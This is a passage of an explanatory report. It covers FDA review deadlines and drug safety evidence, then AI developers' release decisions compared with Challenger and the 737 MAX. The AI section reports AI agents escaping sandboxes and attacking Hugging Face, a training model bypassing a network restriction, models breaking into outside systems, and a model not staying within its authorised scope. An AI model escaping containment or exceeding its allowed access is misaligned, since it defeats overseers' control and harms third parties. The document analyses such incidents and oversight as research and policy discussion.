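Congress had not approved the programme. Representative Frank Pallone and Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Makary in November 2025 with concerns about corruption and rushed reviews (Fierce Pharma's *Lawmakers probe FDA's new priority voucher program*). Representative Jake Auchincloss called the vouchers illegal and cited senior FDA whistleblowers who described a "culture of fear" (Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss' *Auchincloss Calls FDA Voucher Program 'Illegal,' Warns Of Political Pressure* (2026)). In June 2026, critics wrote a letter, published by the consumer group CSPI (2026), objecting to the political selection of drugs and to a timetable they considered dangerous. Drug companies, including Johnson & Johnson and Merck, mostly wanted clearer rules.

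Makary left in May 2026. In November, six unnamed sources told Reuters that the FDA had shelved the programme. The agency still accepted voucher applications but did not act on them, and the council of political appointees had stopped operating, according to BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. By then the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers. An FDA spokesperson said work on the programme was "ongoing". Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026) reports that career scientists had taken back control of the timetables, and that the nine drugs still in the programme might return to standard reviews.

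Under the original bargain, the FDA got money for reviewers in exchange for faster reviews. The vouchers required it to work much faster still while it was losing staff. The FDA has lost about 20% of its workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Trump's FDA Pick Heidi Overton Collapses Before Senate Vote* gives the government's count, a drop of 4,550 employees by April 2026, and adds that senior scientists responsible for vaccines and drug safety left afterwards.

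Those figures cover the whole agency, which also regulates food and tobacco, so they do not show how many drug reviewers left. But if a review team loses a fifth of its members and keeps the same workload and goal dates, the average application gets a fifth less reviewer time unless the remaining members work longer hours or more efficiently. The FDA's performance figures would not reveal this if decisions still came out on time.

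Outside advice also became scarcer. At a hearing in September 2026, Senator Chris Murphy said the administration had eliminated 27% of advisory boards since January 2025. But since May, the FDA's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, has brought back its advisory committee meetings, according to BioSpace's *White House yanks Overton nomination hours before committee vote*.

### The renewal due in 2027

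The fee law expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA published its proposed agreement with the industry in August 2026 and took public comments until 16 October. It must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

Besides the extension for factory problems, the proposal includes an outside study of how the FDA handles first-round reviews. The assessors would examine approvals, refusals and extensions, and suggest ways to reduce avoidable refusals and missed dates. The study's stated purpose does not include finding out whether drugs approved close to the goal date are less safe. The FDA would continue to use fees for Sentinel. It would also keep one deadline related to drugs already on sale, committing to respond within 90 days to 90% of companies' plans for checking whether their risk management measures work.

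The FDA has no confirmed commissioner to take the proposal to Congress. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, on 17 November 2026, and Democrats will take control of the Senate in January. Lupkin (2026), in *After the White House pulls its nominee to lead the FDA*, reports that the withdrawal restarted a 210-day limit on how long an acting commissioner can serve. Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA deputy commissioner, told her that the agency's condition mattered more than who led it, and that staff cuts, unfilled posts and political interference had left it in poor shape.

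Congress treats the renewal as a bill it has to pass because the fees pay for so much of the FDA's work, so legislators and lobbyists try to attach other changes to it, which can slow it down. In 2022 the President signed the renewal on 30 September, the last day of the old law. If the 2027 renewal is signed after 30 September, the FDA will lose its authority to collect new fees, while companies will still expect decisions on applications they already paid for.

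## Whether review deadlines make approved drugs less safe

The FDA says its review deadlines have not lowered its standards. Researchers can check this claim better for drugs than for spacecraft or airliners, because the agency has approved hundreds of drugs under similar rules and public records show what happened to them afterwards. In 2008, researchers at Harvard reported that drugs approved just before their deadlines had more safety problems than others. FDA economists rejected the finding, and later studies have disagreed about it.

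### Approvals bunch before the goal date

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, examined the timing of FDA approvals back to 1950 and found that once the agency had deadlines, its approvals bunched in the two months before them. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) extended the data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which covered 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still waiting, adjusting for the agency's staff size, the application year and the company.

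The table gives their results for standard drugs. Each figure is a multiple of the approval rate in the same month of review before deadlines existed. The paper calls the reference point a "baseline", but this type of statistical model can only compare the same month under different rules.

| Month of review | Under the 12-month deadline | Under the 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 times | 7.8 times |
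| 12 | 11.7 times | 3.8 times |
| 14 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |

When the deadline moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved with it. More staff or better applications might have sped up all reviews, but they would not explain why approvals clustered in one month and then in another. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the FDA's approval rate in month six was about 17 times what it had been. Approvals were less concentrated around the deadlines than the theory predicts, though. The rate for priority drugs was still 11 times the old one in month seven, and the fall after the 10-month deadline could be due to chance.

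Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007), in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, explain the pattern by the FDA's incentives. A decision made on the last permitted day counts as much towards the 90% target as one made months earlier, and a late decision doesn't count at all. Managers therefore have the most reason to finish a review just before the deadline and much less reason to hurry once it has passed. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter says that missing a single deadline mainly damages the FDA's reputation.

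Bunching alone does not show that reviewers did worse work. The 2007 paper compares the deadline to a dean's rule that professors may spend no more than 30 minutes on each term paper. The rule changes nothing for a professor who already took 15 minutes. A professor who used to take an hour will finish sooner, but someone still has to check whether the grading got worse.

### What happened to the drugs afterwards

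The 2008 study compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at any other time. According to the trade magazine MM+M, 14% of the 97 drugs in the first group later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of the 216 others.

Researchers usually express such a gap as an odds ratio. The percentages imply that about 14 of the 97 drugs had problems and 83 did not, so their odds were 14/83, or 0.17. If seven of the other 216 had problems, their odds were 7/209, or 0.033. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5. But 3% of 216 could also mean six drugs, which would raise the ratio to 5.9. If the comparison group had ten problem drugs instead of seven, the ratio would fall to 3.5.

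The ratio has a wide margin of error because it depends so much on a few drugs. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/14 + 1/83 + 1/7 + 1/209), or 0.48, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 13. The 21 drugs with problems account for 93% of the variance, so narrowing the interval much would require more drugs with problems, and adding hundreds of trouble-free drugs would hardly help.

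The intervals are even wider when each kind of problem is considered separately. The studies counted drugs withdrawn for safety reasons, drugs that later received a boxed warning (the strongest warning on an FDA label), and drugs whose maker stopped selling at least one form, such as a particular tablet. The 2012 intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Later event | Odds ratio in 2008 study (95% interval) | Odds ratio in 2012 study (95% interval) |
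|---|---|---|
| Safety withdrawal | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 31.8) |
| New boxed warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| Discontinued form | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

The withdrawal figures are compatible with either a modest or an enormous increase in risk. The 2012 study also found about 70% more safety alerts for drugs approved just before the deadline. However, its 337 drugs, approved between 1993 and 2007, must have included most of those in the first study, so the result isn't independent confirmation.

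The result for discontinued forms was the most precise in 2008, but it did not hold up in 2012. It was also the least relevant to safety. *US postmarketed drug removals* points out that a company can stop selling a drug while the FDA's approval remains in force, and that companies often do so because few people buy it.

Carpenter and colleagues suspected that most of the harm came from the final weeks of a review, when the FDA and the company settle the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff described a rush to finish labels at the end of a review. Outside advisers also met about fewer drugs once the FDA had deadlines. Drugs approved just before their deadline seemed less likely to have had such a meeting than other drugs with deadlines, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the paper's two models.

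If this explanation is right, the FDA may have been right to approve a drug but left a dose limit or a warning against taking it with another medicine off the label. A boxed warning added two years later would be a late correction. But the FDA also adds boxed warnings when it learns of a side effect that no reviewer could have seen in the trials, and the statistics combine both kinds of warning.

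### The FDA's objections

Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, disputed the 2008 results in a letter to the journal that published them. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later made a similar case against the 2012 study, arguing that it omitted obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result) and that its data contained several clear errors. When they corrected the data and added the variables, the link between time constraints and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

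In such small samples, an error of a few weeks in one goal date can move a withdrawn drug from one group to the other, and a few such errors could create or remove the whole effect. The FDA's staff know the dates better than anyone outside the agency, but they also had a stake in defending its reviews, much as Carpenter had a stake in his finding.

The agency's economists then published their own study, based on an internal database. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) followed 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had been taken off the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. The time between a drug's approval and its FDA goal date did not predict either outcome.

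With so few withdrawals, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose the FDA approved the same share of these drugs just before the deadline as in the 2008 data, or about 68 of the 219. The odds ratio for withdrawals would then have to reach about 3.4 to be statistically significant. If approval just before the deadline doubled the odds of withdrawal, a study of this size would miss the effect about four times in five. It had a better chance of detecting a rise in boxed warnings, but would still have missed a doubling of the odds more than half the time.

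The authors concluded that these problems "are not discernible during a pre-marketing review" and might therefore be unavoidable with current data. That goes further than their evidence, because they tested features that are easy to count, such as the size of the trials and the timing of the decision. A reviewer with another month might notice a pattern in the patient records that doesn't show up in any of these measures.

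### Whether the late drugs were harder cases

The most serious doubt about the Harvard results is that the drugs approved at the deadline may have been riskier to begin with, which is a selection problem. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, but one with a worrying signal in its trials takes all the time available. That drug is also more likely to cause safety problems after approval, however carefully they study it.

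An invented example shows how large a false effect this can create. It has 200 easy drugs, of which 2% will later have a serious problem, and 100 hard ones, of which 12% will. The FDA approves 30 of the easy drugs and 70 of the hard ones just before their goal dates. About 9% of the drugs approved near the deadline will have problems, compared with 3.5% of the rest. That is an odds ratio of 2.7, even though the deadlines caused none of the problems.

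The FDA's economists found that priority drugs, which get a six-month review, were 3.5 times as likely as standard drugs to receive a later boxed warning. The shorter review may not explain the difference. According to Mezher (2017), in *Priority Review Drugs Have Higher Likelihood of Getting Boxed Warning After Approval*, the economists noted that priority drugs treat more serious illnesses, for which doctors accept more risk. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers drugs for rare diseases approved from 1999 to 2018, also linked priority review to serious safety problems in a simple comparison. In an analysis of all the factors together, the independent predictors were a boxed warning at approval and long-term use, rather than priority review.

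Carpenter and colleagues tried to correct for selection by controlling for the disease, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same illness and the company's experience. They also matched drugs approved at the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. Neither method can account for unrecorded factors, such as how worried the reviewers were in the eighth month of review.

Two comparisons in the 2007 paper make selection a less complete explanation. Drugs approved just before the deadline fared worse than those approved after it and those approved very early. If difficulty explained the whole difference, the drugs that took longest should have done at least as badly. But many of those had probably been refused once and reviewed again after the company had a chance to correct the problems, so they are not a clean comparison either.

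In the other test, the researchers compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that took about as long to review before deadlines existed. They report that this comparison supported their main result. The remaining weakness is that the groups come from different decades, and doctors and the FDA have become better at detecting side effects.

### Late approvals in a later sample

The best outside support for the Harvard finding is a 2017 *JAMA* study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues. According to *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017), the study followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. About a third had a safety event after approval. The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 FDA safety communications. Drugs approved near the review deadline had about 1.9 times as many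 events as others (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1).

This estimate is smaller and more precise than Carpenter's, partly because Downing counted milder events, which were more numerous. For example, the FDA may issue a safety communication about a newly suspected risk even when the drug remains a good choice for most patients. The two study periods also overlap, so some drugs appear in both studies.

Downing's team found fewer safety events among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, according to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, so a quick review is not necessarily careless. The finding fits the selection argument, which assumes that the FDA finishes easy cases early. It also fits Carpenter's view that harm comes from running out of time, since a team that finishes weeks before the deadline has not run out, and so the study does not favor either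 explanation.

### The December surge

Regulators also bunch their decisions where no law sets a date. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers more than 8,000 approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. An even spread over the year would put about 8% of approvals in December, but the actual share was 15% in the United States and 21% elsewhere. American approvals were also about 45% more common in the last part of a month than in the first or middle ten days.

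Approvals surge before local holidays. The FDA approves more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving, and regulators in China, Japan and South Korea do the same before the Lunar New Year, but neither speeds up for the other's holiday. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so an annual budget target cannot explain the surge in December. The authors think reviewers want to finish pending work before a break.

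They found about 20% more reports of side effects for drugs approved in December, in both the United States and Europe, after adjusting for the disease and the year. The European estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard, and the American one narrowly misses it. The excess was larger in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December.

Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of selection and found little. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and the result held after adjusting for priority status and for how widely Americans used each drug. They also checked whether companies timed risky applications to fall due in December, but drugs due that month had no more side-effect reports than others.

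This last result fits poorly with the authors' explanation. If haste in December causes the harm, drugs with December deadlines should show at least part of it, because the FDA would have approved many of them that month. Either the sample was too small to show a diluted effect, or the drugs regulators approve in December differ in some way the authors could not measure.

Their estimate of deaths needs similar caution. They multiplied 77 December approvals a year by 1,200 reports per drug and by 20% to get about 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, so they estimated roughly 1,400 deaths a year, or up to 9,000 under other assumptions. But a doctor, a patient or a company can file a report on suspicion, and a seriously ill patient may die of the disease rather than the drug. Many side effects also go unreported. The researchers acknowledged that they could not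 count the patients who benefited from earlier approval.

### Faster review as a whole

The FDA began to charge fees and work to deadlines in 1992, under a new law. Frank and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2014 that 26.7% of drugs approved under the law received a new boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons within 16 years, compared with 21.2% of drugs approved before it. A 2002 GAO report found little change in withdrawals alone, from 3.1% of drugs approved in the eight years before the deadlines to 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after.

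These comparisons are weak evidence about the deadline's effect, because much else changed too. As the United States became the first market for most new drugs, fewer dangers emerged abroad before the FDA had to decide. More would then have emerged after American approval even if reviewers had worked as well as before.

A steady withdrawal rate can also be misleading. *How safe are new drugs?* found no change in the share of drugs eventually withdrawn in Canada across four five-year periods from 1990 to 2009. But reports of side effects there rose by 799% between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions filled rose by only 107%. The paper suggests that if Canada had become better at detecting side effects, the unchanged withdrawal rate could mean that reviews before approval had become less strict.

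The economist Mary Olson found in *The Risk We Bear* (2008) that drugs with faster reviews later had more reports of serious side effects, which is hard to reconcile with Downing's result for the quickest reviews. But the two studies measured different things, and a popular drug can collect thousands of reports without ever receiving a new warning.

Even if faster review causes some deaths, it may prevent more. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the 1992 law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the years lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 56,000. On these figures, patients gained at least two and a half times as many years as they lost. The estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, and it covers the whole law, including the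 extra reviewers, not just the deadlines.

Philipson and Carpenter could both be right. The law as a whole may have saved many lives, and the rush in the last weeks before a deadline may still have caused harm that a better rule would have avoided. Harvard News Office's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals* reports that Carpenter wanted a more flexible system and steadier growth in the FDA's resources, and did not argue for abandoning deadlines.

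More recent work has mostly examined ways of speeding up approval other than review deadlines. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 had a later safety action, usually a new warning or precaution, and two left the market for safety reasons. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts early signs of benefit before a company has shown that patients live longer or feel better. This changes how much evidence the company needs, whereas a review deadline limits how long the FDA has to study that evidence.

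### How large the effect could be

The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approves drugs, but their effect on safety is much less certain. Downing's estimate of a little under twice as many events is more believable than the five- or sevenfold increases in withdrawals, which rest on very few drugs. Selection could account for some or all of that increase, and the FDA's own study is too small to rule it out.

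Even the largest estimates involve few drugs. If the deadline caused the whole gap between 14% and 3%, it led to problems with about 11 of the 97 drugs approved just before it, over more than a decade. One of those drugs could still harm many people if doctors prescribed it widely.

The FDA could narrow the uncertainty with records it already has. Outside researchers generally cannot obtain consistent data on applications the agency refused, so they cannot tell whether a deadline makes reviewers approve drugs they would otherwise have turned down. The FDA could use internal memos to identify which drugs worried their reviewers at the mid-cycle meeting, months before the goal date. It could then compare equally worrying drugs that it ruled on with different amounts of time left, which would deal with much of the selection problem.

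Cohen and colleagues suggest that a regulator could hold the drugs it approves during a rush and review them once more before they go on sale. This precaution does not depend on settling the argument. For the FDA's formal deadlines, the agency could avoid the delay by checking the label again soon after approval. In the 2008 data, that would have meant fewer than ten extra checks a year.

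## How AI developers decide on a release, and how far the older cases resemble it

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, or a new airliner until the FAA certifies it. A new AI model needs no such approval, so the company that built it decides when to release it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published rules for this decision.

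### From training to public release

A developer first trains a model. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well. The developer's staff then use the model, a step called internal deployment, before the developer releases it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes separate safeguards for each stage.

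During research, OpenAI confines its models to isolated computing environments called sandboxes. In July 2026 its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November account, OpenAI then rebuilt its research systems. The environments where it trains its most advanced models no longer connect to the live internet, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

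Internal deployment loosens these limits. Employees can give a model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's good behaviour, on software that blocks forbidden actions, and on live monitoring. It monitors every internal use in which a model has tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Once a model is public, OpenAI also has to guard against misuse by outsiders.

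OpenAI now thinks developers should justify training as well as release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Its aspiration is for these documents to amount to a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI doubted that such a case could yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each more capable generation brings new complexity. It also expects the extra evidence to slow its releases, IT之家 reported.

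A safety case puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, where Thiokol's engineers had expected it to be on the eve of Challenger's launch. But OpenAI would write the case, judge it and profit from the product. Its formal commitments are also looser than its guidelines. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including during development, which allows an early assessment but does not commit OpenAI to one.

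### Who tests, advises and decides

OpenAI tests models in three main ways, according to its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026). It runs fixed sets of tasks designed to provoke known kinds of misbehaviour, watches how models behave in real use, and uses other AI agents to look for new ways to make the models misbehave. Outside testers also examine some models.

OpenAI makes release decisions under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. Its Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several departments, assesses the risks and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Management makes the final decision, The Decoder reported when OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025. The framework has two levels for dangerous capabilities. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during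 development. OpenAI first placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

OpenAI's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). Zico Kolter chairs it, and the OpenAI Foundation has added Paul Christiano, who evaluated advanced models for the US government. The committee lets people outside management delay a release, but only if they learn of a problem in time. The senior NASA officials who approved Challenger's launch could also have stopped it, but nobody told them about the O-rings.

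In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading the work may bring reviewers closer to the models. NASA hoped for a similar effect when it routed technical authority through its centres. The change also leaves OpenAI without a team whose main job is to look for catastrophic risks.

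Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision on a release. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans, and Risk Reports, which assess its models. At both companies, the people with the most say over a release are also responsible for revenue. NASA's shuttle programme manager had a similar conflict, because he was responsible for cost, schedule and safety.

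### Reports of hurried tests

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

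In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

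OpenAI's reply has some merit, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, while a missile can fly only one test at a time. The number of days is therefore a poorer guide to how much testing a model received. But if testers need an average of 60 days to find a certain dangerous capability, and are equally likely to find it on any day, they have about a 95% chance of finding it in 180 days and an 11% chance in seven. To match six months of testing in one week, the newer methods would have to find such faults about 26 times as fast. Automation may achieve that for faults people already know how to test for, but someone still has to think of the other faults before they can be tested for.

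Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources who may have had grievances. But these sources spoke before any disaster, so hindsight did not affect their accounts as it may have affected testimony about Challenger. Neither newspaper identified a serious fault in GPT-4o or a later model that more testing would have revealed, so the reports are fairly good evidence of haste but almost no evidence that it caused harm.

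A lawsuit may produce better records. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these allegations, but a court can order a company to hand over internal messages. Boeing's emails and test records allowed the House committee to trace MCAS through the 737 MAX's certification.

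### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, The Decoder reported. Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

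Anthropic went further in February 2026, when its new policy dropped a pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that tests AI models, lists commitments to halt among the features that developers' policies share.

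There is a serious argument for such exceptions. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes its customers, the public may be no safer, and the careful company will have less money for safety research and less influence over rules. But every company can reason this way. If each will relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful developer sets the standard for all, even if most would prefer a stricter one.

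A company also has to judge what its competitors are doing, often with little information. OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. An executive who wants to release a model can then easily believe that competitors are taking less care over safety. Boeing faced less of this uncertainty, because it knew that Airbus also had to satisfy regulators.

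### Pauses and a shelved model

Both companies have also stopped work for safety reasons, sometimes at a commercial cost. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level as reasons. A month later, a model in training got past a network restriction and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

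Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. In August it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

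These pauses show that a developer can accept a delay. But most came after something had visibly gone wrong, as was the case when NASA grounded the shuttle and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost", but it has not published a figure, and it made the claim while arguing that its competitors should accept shared standards.

A better counterexample is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A test result apparently stopped a scheduled release before the product had harmed any customer. Thiokol's engineers could not achieve that in 1986, nor could the Boeing employee who asked about MCAS's single sensor. But this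 is one decision, made two months after an embarrassing attack and while regulators and reporters were watching closely, so it does not show what OpenAI would do without that pressure.

### The case that AI developers resemble NASA and Boeing

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies show the same four mechanisms that preceded Challenger, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant:

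| Mechanism | In an older case | At AI developers, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | The launch schedule shifted the burden of proof onto engineers who wanted to wait | Competition makes any test that could delay a release look like an obstacle |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight made O-ring erosion seem more acceptable | Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
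| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island handled odd readings informally, and people who could have acted never heard of them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the FAA's certification work | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

They conclude that a company can complete every step of its safety process and still drift towards disaster. Adding steps would not help much, because people would carry them out under the same pressure. Among other remedies, they want developers to release models in stages and to provide new evidence of safety before each wider stage. They argue that a company that goes ahead with the next stage unless someone can show it is dangerous has repeated NASA's reversal of the burden of proof.

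Of the four, production pressure has the strongest evidence, since newspapers and the companies themselves have described it. False assurance is harder to establish, because OpenAI, at least, warned in December that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. For structural secrecy, the paper relies largely on safety researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that products had taken priority. People who resign in protest are probably more critical than those who stay, but several independent accounts of the same problem deserve attention.

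AI developers have never had a regulator like the FAA, which certified airliners for decades before it delegated so much of the work, so "erosion" is not quite the right word for the fourth mechanism in their case. Their position is weaker than Boeing's in one respect, since nobody outside the company has ever been legally responsible for the decision to release. Without such a regulator, there is also no direct equivalent to the remedies for Boeing, which mostly restored contact between its employees and the FAA.

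Challenger involved at least three of the paper's four mechanisms: pressure to fly more often, false assurance from past flights, and objections that never reached top officials. The paper also claims that each older case featured only one, while AI developers combine all four. AI developers are therefore less unusual than it suggests.

Barkett and colleagues argue that normalization of deviance occurs across industries, citing a review of 33 studies that found it in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But researchers who study it tend to choose workplaces where they expect to find it, so the review is weak evidence of how common it is or how often it ends in an accident.

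The paper acknowledges that its comparison has limits. It offers no "smoking gun", and accepts that resignations and revised policies could also come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. AI failures are harder to define and measure than a burnt O-ring. AI companies also discuss their own dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, and many employ large safety teams. The paper doubts that awareness is enough while the organisations stay the same, but concedes that this is hard to verify.

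They do propose a useful test. If a company is learning, its safety policies should change when it gets new information about safety. If it is normalizing deviance, they should loosen when competitors advance. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. OpenAI added its clause about other developers, and Anthropic dropped its pledge, in response to competition. But OpenAI also made its rules stricter after its own failures, by adding isolated training systems and safety documents. Four changes at two companies are too few to show which pattern prevails, but anyone can repeat the test as the companies publish new versions of their policies.

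### No agreed standard to depart from

Normalization of deviance requires a standard that people deviate from. In the O-ring and foam cases, investigators could identify a standard and count the flights that had not met it.

AI developers have few standards of this kind. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found no stable scientific consensus, and noted that most AI risk standards date from before general-purpose models and cover narrower systems. Safety engineers normally begin by stating what a product is for and how people might misuse it, but even this step is difficult for a general-purpose model. An airliner carries passengers between airports, while a model's uses depend on the instructions, tools and other software that people combine with it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the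 ways people could misuse their models.

This makes drift harder to see. If a company decides that a model which disobeys instructions in one test out of 500 is good enough, nobody can tell whether the company is violating an existing standard or setting a new one. This also limits what an independent technical authority, like the one proposed for NASA, could do for AI, because someone has to write a requirement before the authority can refuse to waive it.

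OpenAI has proposed log-perplexity as a starting point for a shared measure. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower score is better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, figures published by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, show that the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for recent models. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and to pass it only after meeting a specific goal for monitoring their models.

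The score is hard to compare between companies because they train on different data and divide text into different units. It also doesn't capture improvements from later training in reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from tests on the company's private code. Most importantly, the score measures capability, not safety. Developers could use it to decide when they need to provide more evidence of safety, but they would still have to agree on how much is enough.

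### A new model every few months

Regulators spent almost five years reviewing the first 737 MAX. OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Astra's Critical rating at the start of September 2026, planned to release it in October, and by early December had published safety documents for GPT-6.2. Even a one-year review would finish after the company had moved on to another model.

Past success is weaker evidence of safety for AI models than it was for the shuttle. Challenger's managers could point to 24 earlier flights of much the same machine, while most of an AI developer's trouble-free releases were of less capable models. Short release cycles also encourage developers to test only what has changed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned automated tests, supplemented by deeper reviews, for models it updates without full retraining. Boeing's amended certificate followed a similar principle, and reviewers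 who had studied an early version of MCAS missed the stronger one. The risk may be greater with AI, because retraining can alter a model's behaviour in areas its developers did not mean to change.

Frequent releases have advantages too. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or restrict it within hours, while airlines will have until 2029 to fit the new angle-of-attack system to their existing MAXs. A missed date also matters less when another version is due soon. NASA could have made that argument for waiting, since a shuttle that did not fly in January could fly in February, but managers worried that each delay would push back later flights. AI developers may have the same worry if customers and investors come to expect a new model every few months.

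### Harm before release

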